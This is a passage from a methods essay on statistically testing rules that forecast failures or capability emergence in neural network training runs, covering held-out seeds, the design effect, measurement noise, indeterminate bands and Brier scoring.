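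Moving the threshold would not have fixed the rule, because in one of the missed runs the fraction fell by only 0.007, far less than in at least one healthy run. But some of the later runs also used different training data or a modified network, so the result doesn't show how the rule would have done on runs that differed only in their seed.

New seeds also show how much a threshold varies between runs. In two new seeds of Hwang and Hwang's experiment with the majority reward, the language model collapsed at an exploration strength of 0.600 in one and 0.476 in the other, although both recovered at about 0.72. A collapse threshold fitted to either run would have been wrong for the other. Hwang and Hwang's derived boundaries held for both runs because the theory makes no prediction for the range between those boundaries.

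### What counts as one observation

The first version of the world-model study reported that the reward observability fraction tracked performance, with a rank correlation of −0.71. That number came from a hundred checkpoints of a single run, which count as only one observation for a claim about runs. The researchers had also averaged performance over seven neighbouring checkpoints at a time, which makes adjacent values even more alike. When they calculated the same correlation in other runs, it ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. Both collapsed and healthy runs included positive and negative correlations, so the researchers withdrew the claim.

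*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. In its example, a million data packets pass through a single simulation of a communication network, but they count as only one experiment. The guide advises reducing each independent run to one number and calculating everything else from those numbers.

Separate runs can depend on each other too. K2-Horizon's forty-odd restarts from one checkpoint, for example, are closer to one failure than to forty.

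Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, quantified the harm from this kind of dependence. Their preprint studies stores of notes rather than training. In each run, a language model answers a question from a store of notes and writes its answer back into the store. Nine of the ten original notes are false, and the outcome is the share of false notes after 150 steps. Five models ran with three seeds each. The false share ended at 0.306 or lower in eight of the 15 runs and at 0.512 or higher in the other seven, so it looked as if a store always ends up at one extreme or the other.

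In this experiment, the seed selects the topic and the planted falsehood, so all five models with the same seed face the same falsehood. If m runs share each seed and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the effective number of observations is

(number of runs) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. In a related experiment with nine seeds, Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.69 between runs that share a seed. With five models per seed, that gives a design effect of about 3.75, so the 15 runs carried about as much information as four independent observations. Three seeds had been too few to reveal the correlation. In the related experiment, differences between seeds explained 2% of the variation after three seeds and 69% after nine.

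They then wrote down a criterion allowing at most 10% of runs to end inside the gap, and ran the five models on 44 new seeds, for a total of 220 runs. Eight runs (3.6%) ended inside the gap, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. So the gap is real, though not empty. The earlier runs had split nearly evenly between the two extremes, but 39 of the new runs ended low and 173 ended high.

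The design effect depends on the quantity being estimated. For the share of runs inside the gap it was only 1.08, because those few runs hardly clustered by seed, so the 220 runs were equivalent to about 204 independent runs. For the average false share, comparable experiments with 44 seeds gave design effects between 3.1 and 3.7, which would make the 220 runs equivalent to about 60 to 70.

Training runs can also share a condition without the researcher noticing. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the starting weights but not the data order, so all three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. This may matter little for the ordinary spread in results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when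 only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. But data order may matter more for failures. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, changing only the data order gave mostly near-identical results and a few outliers that resembled failed runs. A test with one fixed data order could miss such failures or produce the same one in every run.

A plan can specify what the seed controls and which seeds to use. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), each seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training environments and the random choices of action. Before any run started, the researchers wrote down three pilot seeds and a rule for drawing 27 more from a random number generator. If they had used the pilot runs to set a threshold, only the other 27 runs would count as held out.

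### The arithmetic of small tests

Suppose a rule raises no false alarms on ten healthy runs. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.26. Ten runs without a false alarm therefore rule out only false-alarm rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. Similarly, 15 correct predictions out of 15 show only that the accuracy exceeds 82%, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05.

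| Result on independent runs | One-sided 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 false alarms in 10 | at most 26% |
| 0 false alarms in 33 | at most 9% |
| 0 false alarms in 59 | at most 5% |
| 5 correct out of 5 | at least 55% |
| 9 correct out of 10 | at least 61% |
| 10 correct out of 10 | at least 74% |
| 15 correct out of 15 | at least 82% |

Wang's alarm caught all three collapses in the held-out runs and gave a false alarm on one of the eleven healthy runs. Taken separately, these counts are consistent with a catch rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 36%. The alarm's real error rates are therefore very uncertain, although luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

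Failed runs are often harder to collect than healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues trained 20 runs on clean text at each model size, and none diverged, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14% at each size. At a 2% failure rate, it would take about 500 runs to see ten failures. Researchers can get more failures by choosing a harsher configuration, such as contaminated text, but the test then applies to that configuration.

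### A baseline without a mechanism

A threshold that does well on held-out runs may still predict failure no better than the loss does. In the preprint *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) show how well training failure can be predicted without explaining it. They trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs (passes through the training data), using three architectures and two datasets and varying the learning rate, batch size and two other settings. They counted a run as failed if its loss became undefined or its final accuracy fell below a minimum fixed in advance. They set aside 20% of the configurations before developing their predictor.

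The predictor is a large collection of small decision trees. Its inputs are the four settings and measurements from the first five epochs, including the loss, the training accuracy, how consistently the gradients point in one direction and how much the weights have grown. It does not represent why runs fail. Of the 782 held-out runs that trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 289 failed after the fifth epoch, and the predictor missed 19 of them. Its reported precision implies about 12 false alarms among the 493 healthy runs. Its AUC was 0.993.

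The accuracy in that group was 96%. The failure rate was 37% because the researchers had deliberately sampled many settings near the border between success and failure. If only 2% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 97.5%, but more than half of the predicted failures would be wrong. A rule that always predicts success would be more accurate, at 98%.

Most of the predictor's skill comes from the loss and accuracy curves. Adding gradient and weight measurements raised the AUC by between 0.002 and 0.021, depending on the group and the task. So an explanation based on the network's internals has to outperform a predictor that uses only the curves, on the same held-out runs and at the same decision step. If it doesn't, it may still be true, but its correct predictions are no reason to prefer it.

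The comparison between the marker and the curves depends only on the runs where their predictions disagree. If there are five such runs and the marker is right on all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/32. With fewer than five disagreements, the result cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level, however many runs the test includes.

Naik and colleagues suspect that the split between fitting and held-out runs made prediction somewhat easier. Because they concentrated their sampling near the border, some held-out configurations probably have near-duplicates among those used for fitting. A predictor can then succeed by matching a held-out run to its near-duplicate. They removed 200 duplicate records, but not the near-duplicates. Holding out a whole region of settings, such as every learning rate above a certain value, would be a harder test.

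They also never trained the same configuration with two seeds, so their result is little evidence about runs like Oskin's, which differ only in the seed. For such runs the researcher would have to fit a new baseline on the curves alone, because the settings are the same in every run.

The predictor was applied unchanged to new architectures and datasets to predict whether each run would finish in the better half of its group. Its AUC was at least 0.979 when transferred in either direction between ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network. It fell to 0.716 when transferred from ResNet-18 to a simple network without convolutions, even though both were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. The cause of this drop has not been confirmed.

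A ResNet-18 predictor fitted to CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 0.922 on Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset. But its predictions of final accuracy were wrong by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a predictor fitted to Fashion-MNIST. The predictor still ranked the runs mostly correctly, but a threshold also depends on the scale of the predictions, which did not carry over.

### A forecast on new seeds and new configurations

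Howe (2026) put a rule through several of these stages in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an unreviewed, single-author preprint. The rule predicts when a capability will appear, not whether a run will fail, but the test has the same form.

The capability is induction, which means predicting that a token will be followed by the same token that followed it before. Induction requires an earlier component, a previous-token head, which is a part of the transformer's attention that attends to the token one position back. Howe's marker is the strength of this attention in the first layer, and the threshold is 0.10. The event is the first time that repetition improves the model's predictions by at least 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold increase in probability, in two consecutive measurements.

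Howe first defined the event as the point where a run reaches half of its own maximum. This relative rule failed twice. In one public model, a late outlier raised the maximum and so shifted the supposed time of the event, although nothing had changed when the capability appeared. Howe replaced the rule with a fixed threshold of 2 nats.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and learned an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. This spread is modest, with a ratio of 1.31, just above Howe's registered minimum of 1.3, but a forecast based only on the configuration would give the same step for every run. The marker ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977, and crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before induction appeared.

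A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, also reaching a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe chose this rule's threshold with hindsight, which favored it. Even so, its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the loss crossed the threshold after the event. The marker did not beat the loss rule on rank correlation, the measure Howe had registered for comparing them. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and argues that a forecast needs two scores, one for ranking and one for lead time. That is reasonable, since a rule that only detects the event as it happens can rank runs perfectly.

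Howe predicted the step of each event by adding 975 to the step at which the marker crossed its threshold, and used 15 of the 30 runs to set a margin of 150 steps either way. In the other 15 runs, every event fell within that margin. By the arithmetic above, that shows coverage of at least 82%. Howe concedes that this stage was not blind. The 975 is the median over all 30 runs, so the held-out half probably helped to set it, and the 82% may be too high.

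The next two tests were blind. Howe published the complete rule before training ten runs of a wider network on text with less repetition, and all ten events fell inside the predicted intervals. In ten runs on a new artificial language with different statistics, nine events fell inside the intervals. These are good results for a rule that nobody refitted. The lower confidence bounds on the success rate are 74% and 61%.

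Another experiment showed why the rule had held in the two blind tests. Those tests had changed the network and the language, neither of which had much effect on the pace of learning. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a fixed lead of 975 steps would have been far too short for those runs.

In 80 earlier runs, Howe found that the marker typically crossed its threshold about 84% of the way to the event. The new rule therefore predicts that the event will occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the crossing. In five runs at a new learning rate, every event fell within that range. However, the new range is much easier to satisfy than the old one because it is wider. After a crossing at step 5,500, the old interval was 300 steps wide, while the new one is 1,375 steps wide, which is most of the range over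 which the original 30 runs varied. The measured ratios of event step to crossing step are better evidence for the new rule, because they all lay between 1.16 and 1.23, close to the 1.19 that Howe expected.

Rules with more fitted parts did worse when the training changed. In earlier experiments on image classifiers, Howe predicted when a network that had long since memorized its training data would begin to generalize. The rule that best controlled false alarms predicted this a median of 10,400 steps ahead on held-out seeds. It failed when Howe changed the size of the weights, because the inputs that suppressed its false alarms depended on that size.

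Howe also claims that public checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual seeds. The preprint first examines five public models, which had only one run per configuration and all developed induction after the same amount of text. But van der Wal and colleagues' runs are also public and include ten seeds at each size, so anyone could apply the frozen rule to them.

### Runs in which the event cannot happen

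All 30 of Howe's ordinary runs learned induction, so they could not provide a false-alarm rate. Censored runs, which the budget cut off before the capability appeared, can't provide one either. Howe therefore built 15 runs in which the capability could not form. Ten trained on the same language with all repetition removed, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The marker produced no false alarms in these runs.

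Howe had registered a different prediction, that the previous-token head would form even without repetition and cause false alarms. But in that language the current token is all one needs to predict the next, so looking back brought no benefit and the marker never exceeded 0.061. Because nothing in those runs would have produced either the marker or the event, a marker for something unrelated might also have given no false alarms.

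Howe then built a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, and registered the prediction that the marker would fail there. The marker raised false alarms in all ten runs in which induction could not form, at steps between 650 and 4,400. A previous-token head is a precondition for induction, but it also helps with other tasks, so its appearance doesn't mean induction will follow.

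The registration also included a remedy, a combined rule that waits until the model shows some benefit from repetition at the same measurement. That second signal was also unreliable alone, briefly raising false alarms in two of ten runs, but the combined rule raised none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that learned induction, it ranked the seeds perfectly and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe discloses that two earlier versions of the language had failed to produce a usable test.

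Across the project, the combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 constructed runs. If these were independent runs of one kind, that would limit the false-alarm rate to 9%. But in most of them the previous-token head alone raised no alarm, so they hardly tested what the combined rule adds to it. Only the ten runs in the last language tested that, and zero false alarms in ten runs is consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

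A test of a failure threshold needs runs in which the marker passes the threshold while the network stays healthy. Changing the random seed may produce very few such runs. For the curvature limit of 2/η they were plentiful, as the healthy networks at the edge of stability showed. A researcher who had tested that limit only on runs with low curvature would have recorded no false alarms.

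## Measurement noise and runs close to the threshold

Suppose a marker has a threshold of 0.10, as Howe's does, and a researcher measures 0.101 in one network at the decision step. A second measurement on different text might give 0.098, which would reverse the prediction. If the first prediction turns out wrong, that is very weak evidence against the explanation.

A correct explanation can give a wrong prediction for three reasons. Noise may put the measured marker on the wrong side of the threshold. Noise in the final evaluation may give the run the wrong failure label. Random events after the decision step may also determine the outcome. Repeating the measurements reduces the first two errors but not the third, because no earlier measurement can predict those events. Estimating each source of error requires a separate experiment.

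### Measuring the same network again

A researcher can estimate the noise in a marker by measuring it several times with the network's weights fixed, each time on a fresh sample of data. The standard deviation of these measurements is the noise, σ.

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, an unreviewed preprint, did this for a success rate. Their network has 450 million parameters and controls a simulated robot. They continued its training by reinforcement learning on seven tasks at once, and the network sometimes lost tasks it could already do. A full evaluation takes 210 attempts, 30 per task. They evaluated one finished network four times, changing only the evaluation's random seed, and its success rate came out as 0.605, 0.629, 0.562 and 0.548. The standard deviation is 0.0375. Chance alone explains most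 of it, because 210 independent attempts with an average success rate of 0.586 would give

√(0.586 × 0.414 / 210) ≈ 0.034.

The same procedure on another network gave a σ of only 0.0147. On a second computer, the healthy starting network gave 0.020, while two networks that had deteriorated in training gave 0.062 and 0.068. If this pattern is general, a researcher who measures σ only on healthy networks will underestimate it for the runs that matter most. But with four measurements of normally distributed noise, the true σ can plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, so even 0.0147 and 0.0375 could come from the same σ. Ten measurements narrow the range to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

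Averaging does not remove an error that repeats in every measurement. The starting network succeeded in 136 of 210 attempts on one computer and 121 on the other. That gap is about 1.5 times the standard deviation expected from chance, so it may not reflect a real difference between the computers. If the difference is real, it shifts every measurement on one computer in the same direction. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu guard against this by comparing each run only with the starting score from its own computer.

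### Evaluating the outcome again

A failure label for an image classifier can be noisy even though repeating the evaluation on the same test images returns the same accuracy, because a different set of images would give a different accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and compared their accuracy on two halves of the test images. The networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

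Jordan also derived a way to separate luck from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get test image i wrong, and n the number of images. If each network's errors on different images were independent, the variance of the error rate across networks would be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Real differences between the networks add to this, because a worse network makes more errors on many images at once. Subtracting the formula's value from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) therefore estimates the variance of the networks' true accuracy. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

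| Training | Observed on the test set | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The fully trained CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42% accuracy. Labeling every network below 94.3% as failed would separate them mostly by chance, and no marker could predict the label. Runs of BERT-large, the larger of the two language models, differ in accuracy by more than measurement noise, so a marker could predict a label based on their accuracy.

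The effect of noise can also depend on how failure is defined. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu count a task as collapsed if its success rate falls below half its starting value, and they registered four ways of applying this rule to evaluations made every 20 iterations. The table shows how many of the seven tasks collapsed in four of their runs. Three runs added a fixed amount of random exploration to the robot's actions, and in the fourth a controller adjusted the amount.

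| Run | Average of last five evaluations | Last evaluation | Two evaluations in a row | Any evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, seed 1337 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed, seed 2337 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed, seed 3337 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Controller, seed 3337 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a run counts as failed when at least one task collapses, the two runs with seed 3337 are healthy under some definitions of collapse and failed under others. The controller run's classification depends on one task with a threshold of 0.20. That task's last three success rates were 0.167, 0.333 and 0.167, or 5, 10 and 5 successes in 30 attempts each. One more success in each of the two low evaluations would have raised both rates to 0.20, which is not below the threshold.

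Suppose a task's true success rate is steady at 0.25 and its threshold is 0.20. An evaluation of 30 attempts will still put it below the threshold 20% of the time. Over ten evaluations, this healthy task has about a 90% chance of falling below the threshold at least once, which the "any evaluation" rule would count as a collapse. Averaging five evaluations, or 150 attempts, reduces the error to about 6%. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu chose that average as their main definition in advance, although it can hide a real collapse that begins in the last evaluation.

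### Randomness in the rest of training

*The FID Lottery* separates variation between training runs from variation between evaluations of one network. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares 50,000 generated images with real ones; a lower value means a closer match. The generator starts each image from random noise, so every new set of images gives a slightly different FID. The researchers trained 25 networks that differed only in the seed and evaluated each on ten sets of images.

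The ten FID scores of a single network had a typical standard deviation of 0.137. The networks' averages had a mean of 34.74 and a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large. Suppose a run fails if its FID is above 35. A network with a true FID of 34.9 would get the wrong label from one evaluation about 23% of the time, and from the average of ten about 1% of the time. But evaluating this network more times does not help predict the result of the next training run. If the true values are normally distributed, about 28% of new runs will end above 35, however precisely anyone measures them.

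A marker might still predict some of that variation. The researchers also trained networks of four sizes for 2 million steps, with up to 25 seeds each. The ranking of the seeds by FID at step 200,000 correlated only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final ranking. Each ranking used averages over ten evaluations, so most of the changes in rank probably came from training rather than measurement noise, and a better marker than FID might have predicted them.

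A researcher can measure how well any marker could predict failure at a given step by saving the complete state of a run at that step and continuing training from it many times, with new random choices each time. If a share q of these continuations fail, the best possible forecast from that state is failure with probability q. Suppose half of the saved states lead to failure 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Even someone who could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of state would mispredict one run in ten on average.

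The random choices have to be new, because otherwise the continuations differ only through small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. *The FID Lottery* tested the effect of those differences by training a network 24 times with identical random choices. The final weights differed by about 5% to 6% of their size, but the networks' FIDs had a standard deviation of only 0.047. Numerical differences may matter more near a boundary between success and failure, which could be why the graphics card changed the outcome for one seed in the earlier world-model study.

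K2-Horizon's repeated restarts resemble this experiment. They are good evidence that failure was almost certain from that checkpoint, at least with the data that came next.

In some configurations, runs split almost evenly between success and failure. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026), an unreviewed, single-author preprint, reports on 20 small world models with identical settings. The outcome was whether a network had learned to infer a property of its simulated environment from how the environment responds over time. Vakalis tried to recover this property from the network's internal state with a linear formula, and set a threshold of 0.03 on R², the share of the property's variation that the formula explains.

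Nine of the 20 runs crossed the threshold, which is consistent with a true share between 23% and 68%. A few earlier runs had already suggested a split. Vakalis left those runs out of the count and registered a prediction that no runs would fall within a band around the threshold, and none did. The empty band makes measurement noise an unlikely cause of the split. If all 20 networks had been nearly alike and close to 0.03, noise could have put about half of them on each side, but some would have landed inside the band.

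At step 4,000 none of the 20 runs had crossed, and by step 16,000 nine had. These counts do not show when those nine runs diverged from the other eleven. The starting weights may have decided the outcome, as the starting probabilities do between Hwang and Hwang's two boundaries, or later random choices may have. Vakalis therefore gives the configuration a probability of crossing and does not predict which runs will cross.

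### The chance of misreading a run

For noise in the marker, we can calculate how often a correct threshold will give the wrong prediction. Let x be a network's true marker value, the average over endlessly many measurements, and let τ be the threshold. A measurement gives x + e, where the error e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If x is above τ, the measurement lands on the wrong side when e is below τ − x. If x is below τ, it does so when e is above τ − x. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the probability is the same in both cases:

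Φ(−|x − τ|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

With a threshold of τ = 0.10 and measurement noise of σ = 0.02, a network with a true value of 0.12 is one standard deviation above the threshold, so a single measurement falls on the wrong side 16% of the time. Averaging four independent measurements halves the noise to 0.01, which puts the network two standard deviations above the threshold and cuts the chance of error to 2.3%. A network at 0.105 needs 64 measurements for the same accuracy.

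The formula treats τ as exact, but a threshold fitted to a few old runs has its own error, and that error is the same for every new run. If the fitted value is too high, the rule will miss failing runs whose marker is just below it, and measuring the marker more times will not help.

It also requires the true value x, which the researcher can only estimate from a noisy measurement. Suppose the measurement is 0.12, and true values vary between networks with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the same size as the noise. The best estimate of x is then 0.10, halfway between the mean and the measurement, because high true values are rare. Since the threshold is also 0.10, the network has a 50% chance of being below it. Ignoring how true values vary between networks would give 16%.

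Saving every network at the decision step solves this problem. Once the predictions are final, the researcher can measure each saved network many more times to find out how far it really was from the threshold.

### When the noise exceeds the differences between runs

Let s be the standard deviation of the true marker values across networks. If a researcher measures every network twice, the two sets of measurements have an expected correlation of

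r = s²/(s² + σ²).

The correlation between a single measurement and the outcome of training cannot exceed √r, where r is the fraction of the variance in measurements that comes from true differences between runs. If the true values have a standard deviation s of 0.01 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.02, r is 0.2 and the limit is about 0.45, even if the true value completely determines the outcome. The limit approaches zero as s does, so a marker that hardly varies between seeds, like Keskin's spectral norm, cannot predict which seeds will fail unless the measurement is almost exact. For the test accuracy of Jordan's fully trained classifiers, r is about 0.05.

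This check takes little compute, because it only requires training some networks as far as the decision step and measuring each one twice. If the two sets of measurements are nearly unrelated, the threshold is not worth testing until the measurement improves.

Noise can also make a perfect marker look mediocre. Suppose the true value is 0.11 in every run that will fail and 0.09 in every run that will not. With σ = 0.02, a single measurement gives an expected AUC of

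Φ(0.02/(0.02√2)) ≈ 0.76,

and the average of four measurements gives 0.92. A researcher who measured each network once might reject the explanation when the only problem was the measurement.

### How many misses to expect

We can work out how many wrong predictions to expect from a correct explanation using estimates of σ and of each run's distance from the threshold. As an example, we consider twelve runs and assume for now that the failure labels are accurate and that the true marker value determines the outcome.

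| Distance from threshold | Runs | Chance of misreading each | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 1σ | 2 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 3σ | 8 | 0.13% | 0.01 |

The expected number of misses is about 0.95, nearly all of it from the four runs close to the threshold. The most likely result is one miss, with a probability of 43%, compared with 33% for no misses, 20% for two and 4% for three or more.

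The location of a miss is more informative than the number of misses. Noise has a 1.1% chance of producing at least one miss among the eight runs far from the threshold, so one miss there is stronger evidence against the explanation than two misses among the four close runs.

This conclusion depends on the other two sources of error, label noise and later randomness. Suppose that together they reverse 5% of outcomes, whatever the marker's value. If measurement noise puts a run on the wrong side of the threshold with probability m, and the other two sources reverse its outcome with probability f, the prediction is wrong with probability m + f − 2mf, because the errors cancel when both occur. With f = 0.05, the expected number of misses rises to 1.45, and the chance of at least one miss among the distant runs rises from 1.1% to 34%. A distant miss would then be unsurprising. Before counting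 it against the explanation, the researcher needs to know how often outcomes change for reasons unrelated to the marker.

Too few misses can be suspicious as well. Twenty runs at 0.5σ from the threshold should produce about six misses, and the chance of none is less than one in a thousand. Having no misses suggests that the researcher overestimated the noise or had seen the outcomes before making the predictions.

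### Forced calls, bands and probabilities

The simplest way to handle a borderline run is to predict its outcome anyway. This suits practical decisions, since someone has to stop the run or let it continue. But it is a poor way to test an explanation when many runs lie close to the threshold, because the score then depends largely on luck.

A researcher can instead set an indeterminate band around the threshold and make no prediction for a run whose measurement falls inside it. For the same twelve runs, again with noise only in the marker, a wider band reduces misses but leaves more runs undecided.

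| Rule | Expected misses | Expected undecided runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced calls | 0.95 | 0 |
| No prediction within 1σ | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| No prediction within 2σ | 0.02 | 4.8 |

The wider band nearly eliminates misses, but it leaves 40% of the runs without a prediction. Some of those are runs at 3σ whose measurements happened to land inside the band.

JCGM 106:2012, a metrology guide on deciding whether a measured item meets a specification, describes a related industrial practice called guard banding. If parts must not be longer than 10 mm, for example, a factory can choose to accept only those that measure less than 9.98 mm. The 0.02 mm between the two limits is the guard band. It lowers the risk of accepting a part that is too long but raises the risk of rejecting a good one.

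A one-sided guard band makes sense for training runs when one kind of error is worse than the other. If stopping a healthy run is the worse error, the researcher could keep τ at 0.10 but predict failure only when the measured value is above 0.14. With σ = 0.02, a healthy network just below 0.10 would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time instead of almost half the time. But the test would miss 84% of failing networks at 0.12 instead of 16%.

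Outcomes can have an ambiguous band too. In another of Vakalis's experiments, the measurements for networks trained on 4, 10 or 20 different episodes fell in an ambiguous band set beforehand. With three runs per setting, Vakalis could not tell whether the networks had learned the property, and reported these settings as undecided rather than as failures to learn.

Probability forecasts avoid the need for a cut-off between definite and undecided predictions. The researcher gives each run a probability p of failing, using a formula fixed in advance. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of

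(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a run's real chance of failing is q, the expected score for that run is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecast can remove the first term. The second is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If q is 0.84, the expected score is 0.134 for an honest forecast, 0.16 for a forecast of certain failure, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

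This method suits a configuration like the one Vakalis studied, where every run has about an even chance of crossing the threshold. Neither a forced call nor a band would express that. Someone who knew only that 45% of the runs cross would forecast 0.45 for each and score 0.2475 on the 20 runs. A marker is useful there if its forecasts score clearly lower on new runs.

However, the Brier score penalizes extremely overconfident forecasts only slightly more than very overconfident ones. If a run fails, a forecast of 1% adds 0.98 to the sum of squared errors and a forecast of 0.01% adds 0.9998, although the second forecast gave failure a hundredth of the probability. A researcher who uses the score should therefore also list the misses far from the threshold.

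### Do noise and bands excuse any miss?

Allowing for noise gives a researcher new ways to save an explanation after a wrong prediction. The researcher can call the run borderline, measure it again until the marker falls on the side of the threshold that matches the outcome, or widen the band in which the explanation makes no prediction so that it includes the run. If the band is wide enough to cover every run, the explanation can never be wrong.

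Even an honest, reasonable choice of noise estimate can favor the explanation. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu had several estimates and used the largest, 0.0375, throughout. They point out that this makes it harder to claim that runs differ but easier to claim that they don't. Their three controller runs had average success rates of 0.585, 0.564 and 0.589. The largest gap, 0.025, is within the noise if σ is 0.0375 but not if it is 0.0147, so they report both comparisons. A large σ also makes it easier to excuse a wrong prediction as noise.

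The registration should also cover measurement noise. Before the test, the researcher estimates σ on spare networks, fixes the width of the band and the number of measurements, and limits the share of runs that can be left undecided. For the invented test of Oskin's 100-degree rule, the registration could add these entries.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Noise | We train five spare networks to step 50,000 and measure the angle ten times in each, on fresh passages. We combine the five variances into one σ before the test runs start. |
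| Band | We make no prediction for a run that measures within 2σ of 100 degrees. |
| Limit | If more than 8 of the 40 runs fall inside the band, the test gives no verdict. |
| Repeat measurements | After publishing the predictions, we measure every saved network ten more times. These measurements change no prediction. |
| Report | We give the number of undecided runs, and the distance of every miss from the threshold in units of σ. |

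A test of a threshold should report the share of undecided runs alongside the accuracy. Suppose a rule leaves 30 of 40 runs undecided and gets nine of the other ten right. Its 90% accuracy covers only a quarter of the runs. If the rule had made a prediction for every run, it could have been right on anywhere from 9 to 39 of the 40, which is too wide a range to support the threshold.

These rules do not make a test reliable if the noise is too large. At the highest noise that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu measured, 0.068, a band of 2σ on each side of the threshold would cover more than a quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. A researcher with noise that large has to measure each network more times or choose configurations whose runs lie farther from the threshold.

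## Whether a correct prediction supports the mechanism

A marker can identify every failed run among new seeds without causing any of the failures. It may be the cause, share a cause with the failure, or be an early stage of it. The one-weight loss has a marker of each kind. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, so runs with a curvature λ above 10 diverge, and every run starts at x = 1 with its own λ. Someone could predict failure from the curvature, which causes it; from the size of the first gradient (λx, which equals λ at the start), which shares that cause; or from the earlier check on whether x has moved away from the bottom after ten steps, which detects an early stage of the failure.

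Each of these markers would have an AUC of 1 on any number of held-out runs. To tell them apart, we have to change them. In a run with λ = 11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and changing the markers has these effects:

| Marker | Relation to the failure | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Causes it | Lower λ from 11 to 9 | The run converges |
| Size of the first gradient | Shares a cause with it (the curvature) | Start at x = 0.5, which halves the gradient | The run still diverges |
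| Distance after ten steps | Is an early stage of it | Move x back to 1 at step ten | The run diverges ten steps later |

Success on held-out runs supports the threshold rule, but it doesn't show whether the marker causes failure or only shares a cause with it. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that the marker causes failure, a 20% chance that the two share a cause, and a 60% chance that the rule matched old runs by coincidence. A held-out test succeeds with probability 0.9 under either of the first two explanations and 0.05 under coincidence. After a success, the chances become 46% for a cause, 46% for a shared cause, and 8% for coincidence. The reader should now trust the rule, but still has no reason to prefer the cause to the shared cause. More tests of the same kind cannot raise the chance that the marker is a cause above 50%.

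The essay *Gears vs Behavior* describes a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using data that contain no information about the gears. A combination of the best entries is extremely accurate on held-out data.

### A forecast of diverging value estimates

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Soft actor-critic, a common method, trains a network called the critic to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The critic learns partly from its own estimates of later actions, so errors can compound and the estimates can grow enormously. In the unreviewed preprint *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which runs this would happen in.

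Bu and colleagues trained simulated robots with unusually wide critics and made four training updates per simulation step. A guard stopped a run if the critic's loss passed 10⁸ or the average size of its estimates, |Q|, passed a million. We call a run failed if the guard stopped it within 80,000 steps. The marker, g, is the slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000. They chose this window after the first 32 runs of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and kept it for all later runs, including those of Ant, a four-legged robot.

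The table gives the AUC of several markers at step 15,000, with each run scored by a formula fitted to the other runs. Dormant units are network units whose output is close to zero.

| Marker | Walker2d (31 of 64 failed) | Ant (11 of 32 failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth, g | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Size of the estimates | 0.788 | 0.974 |
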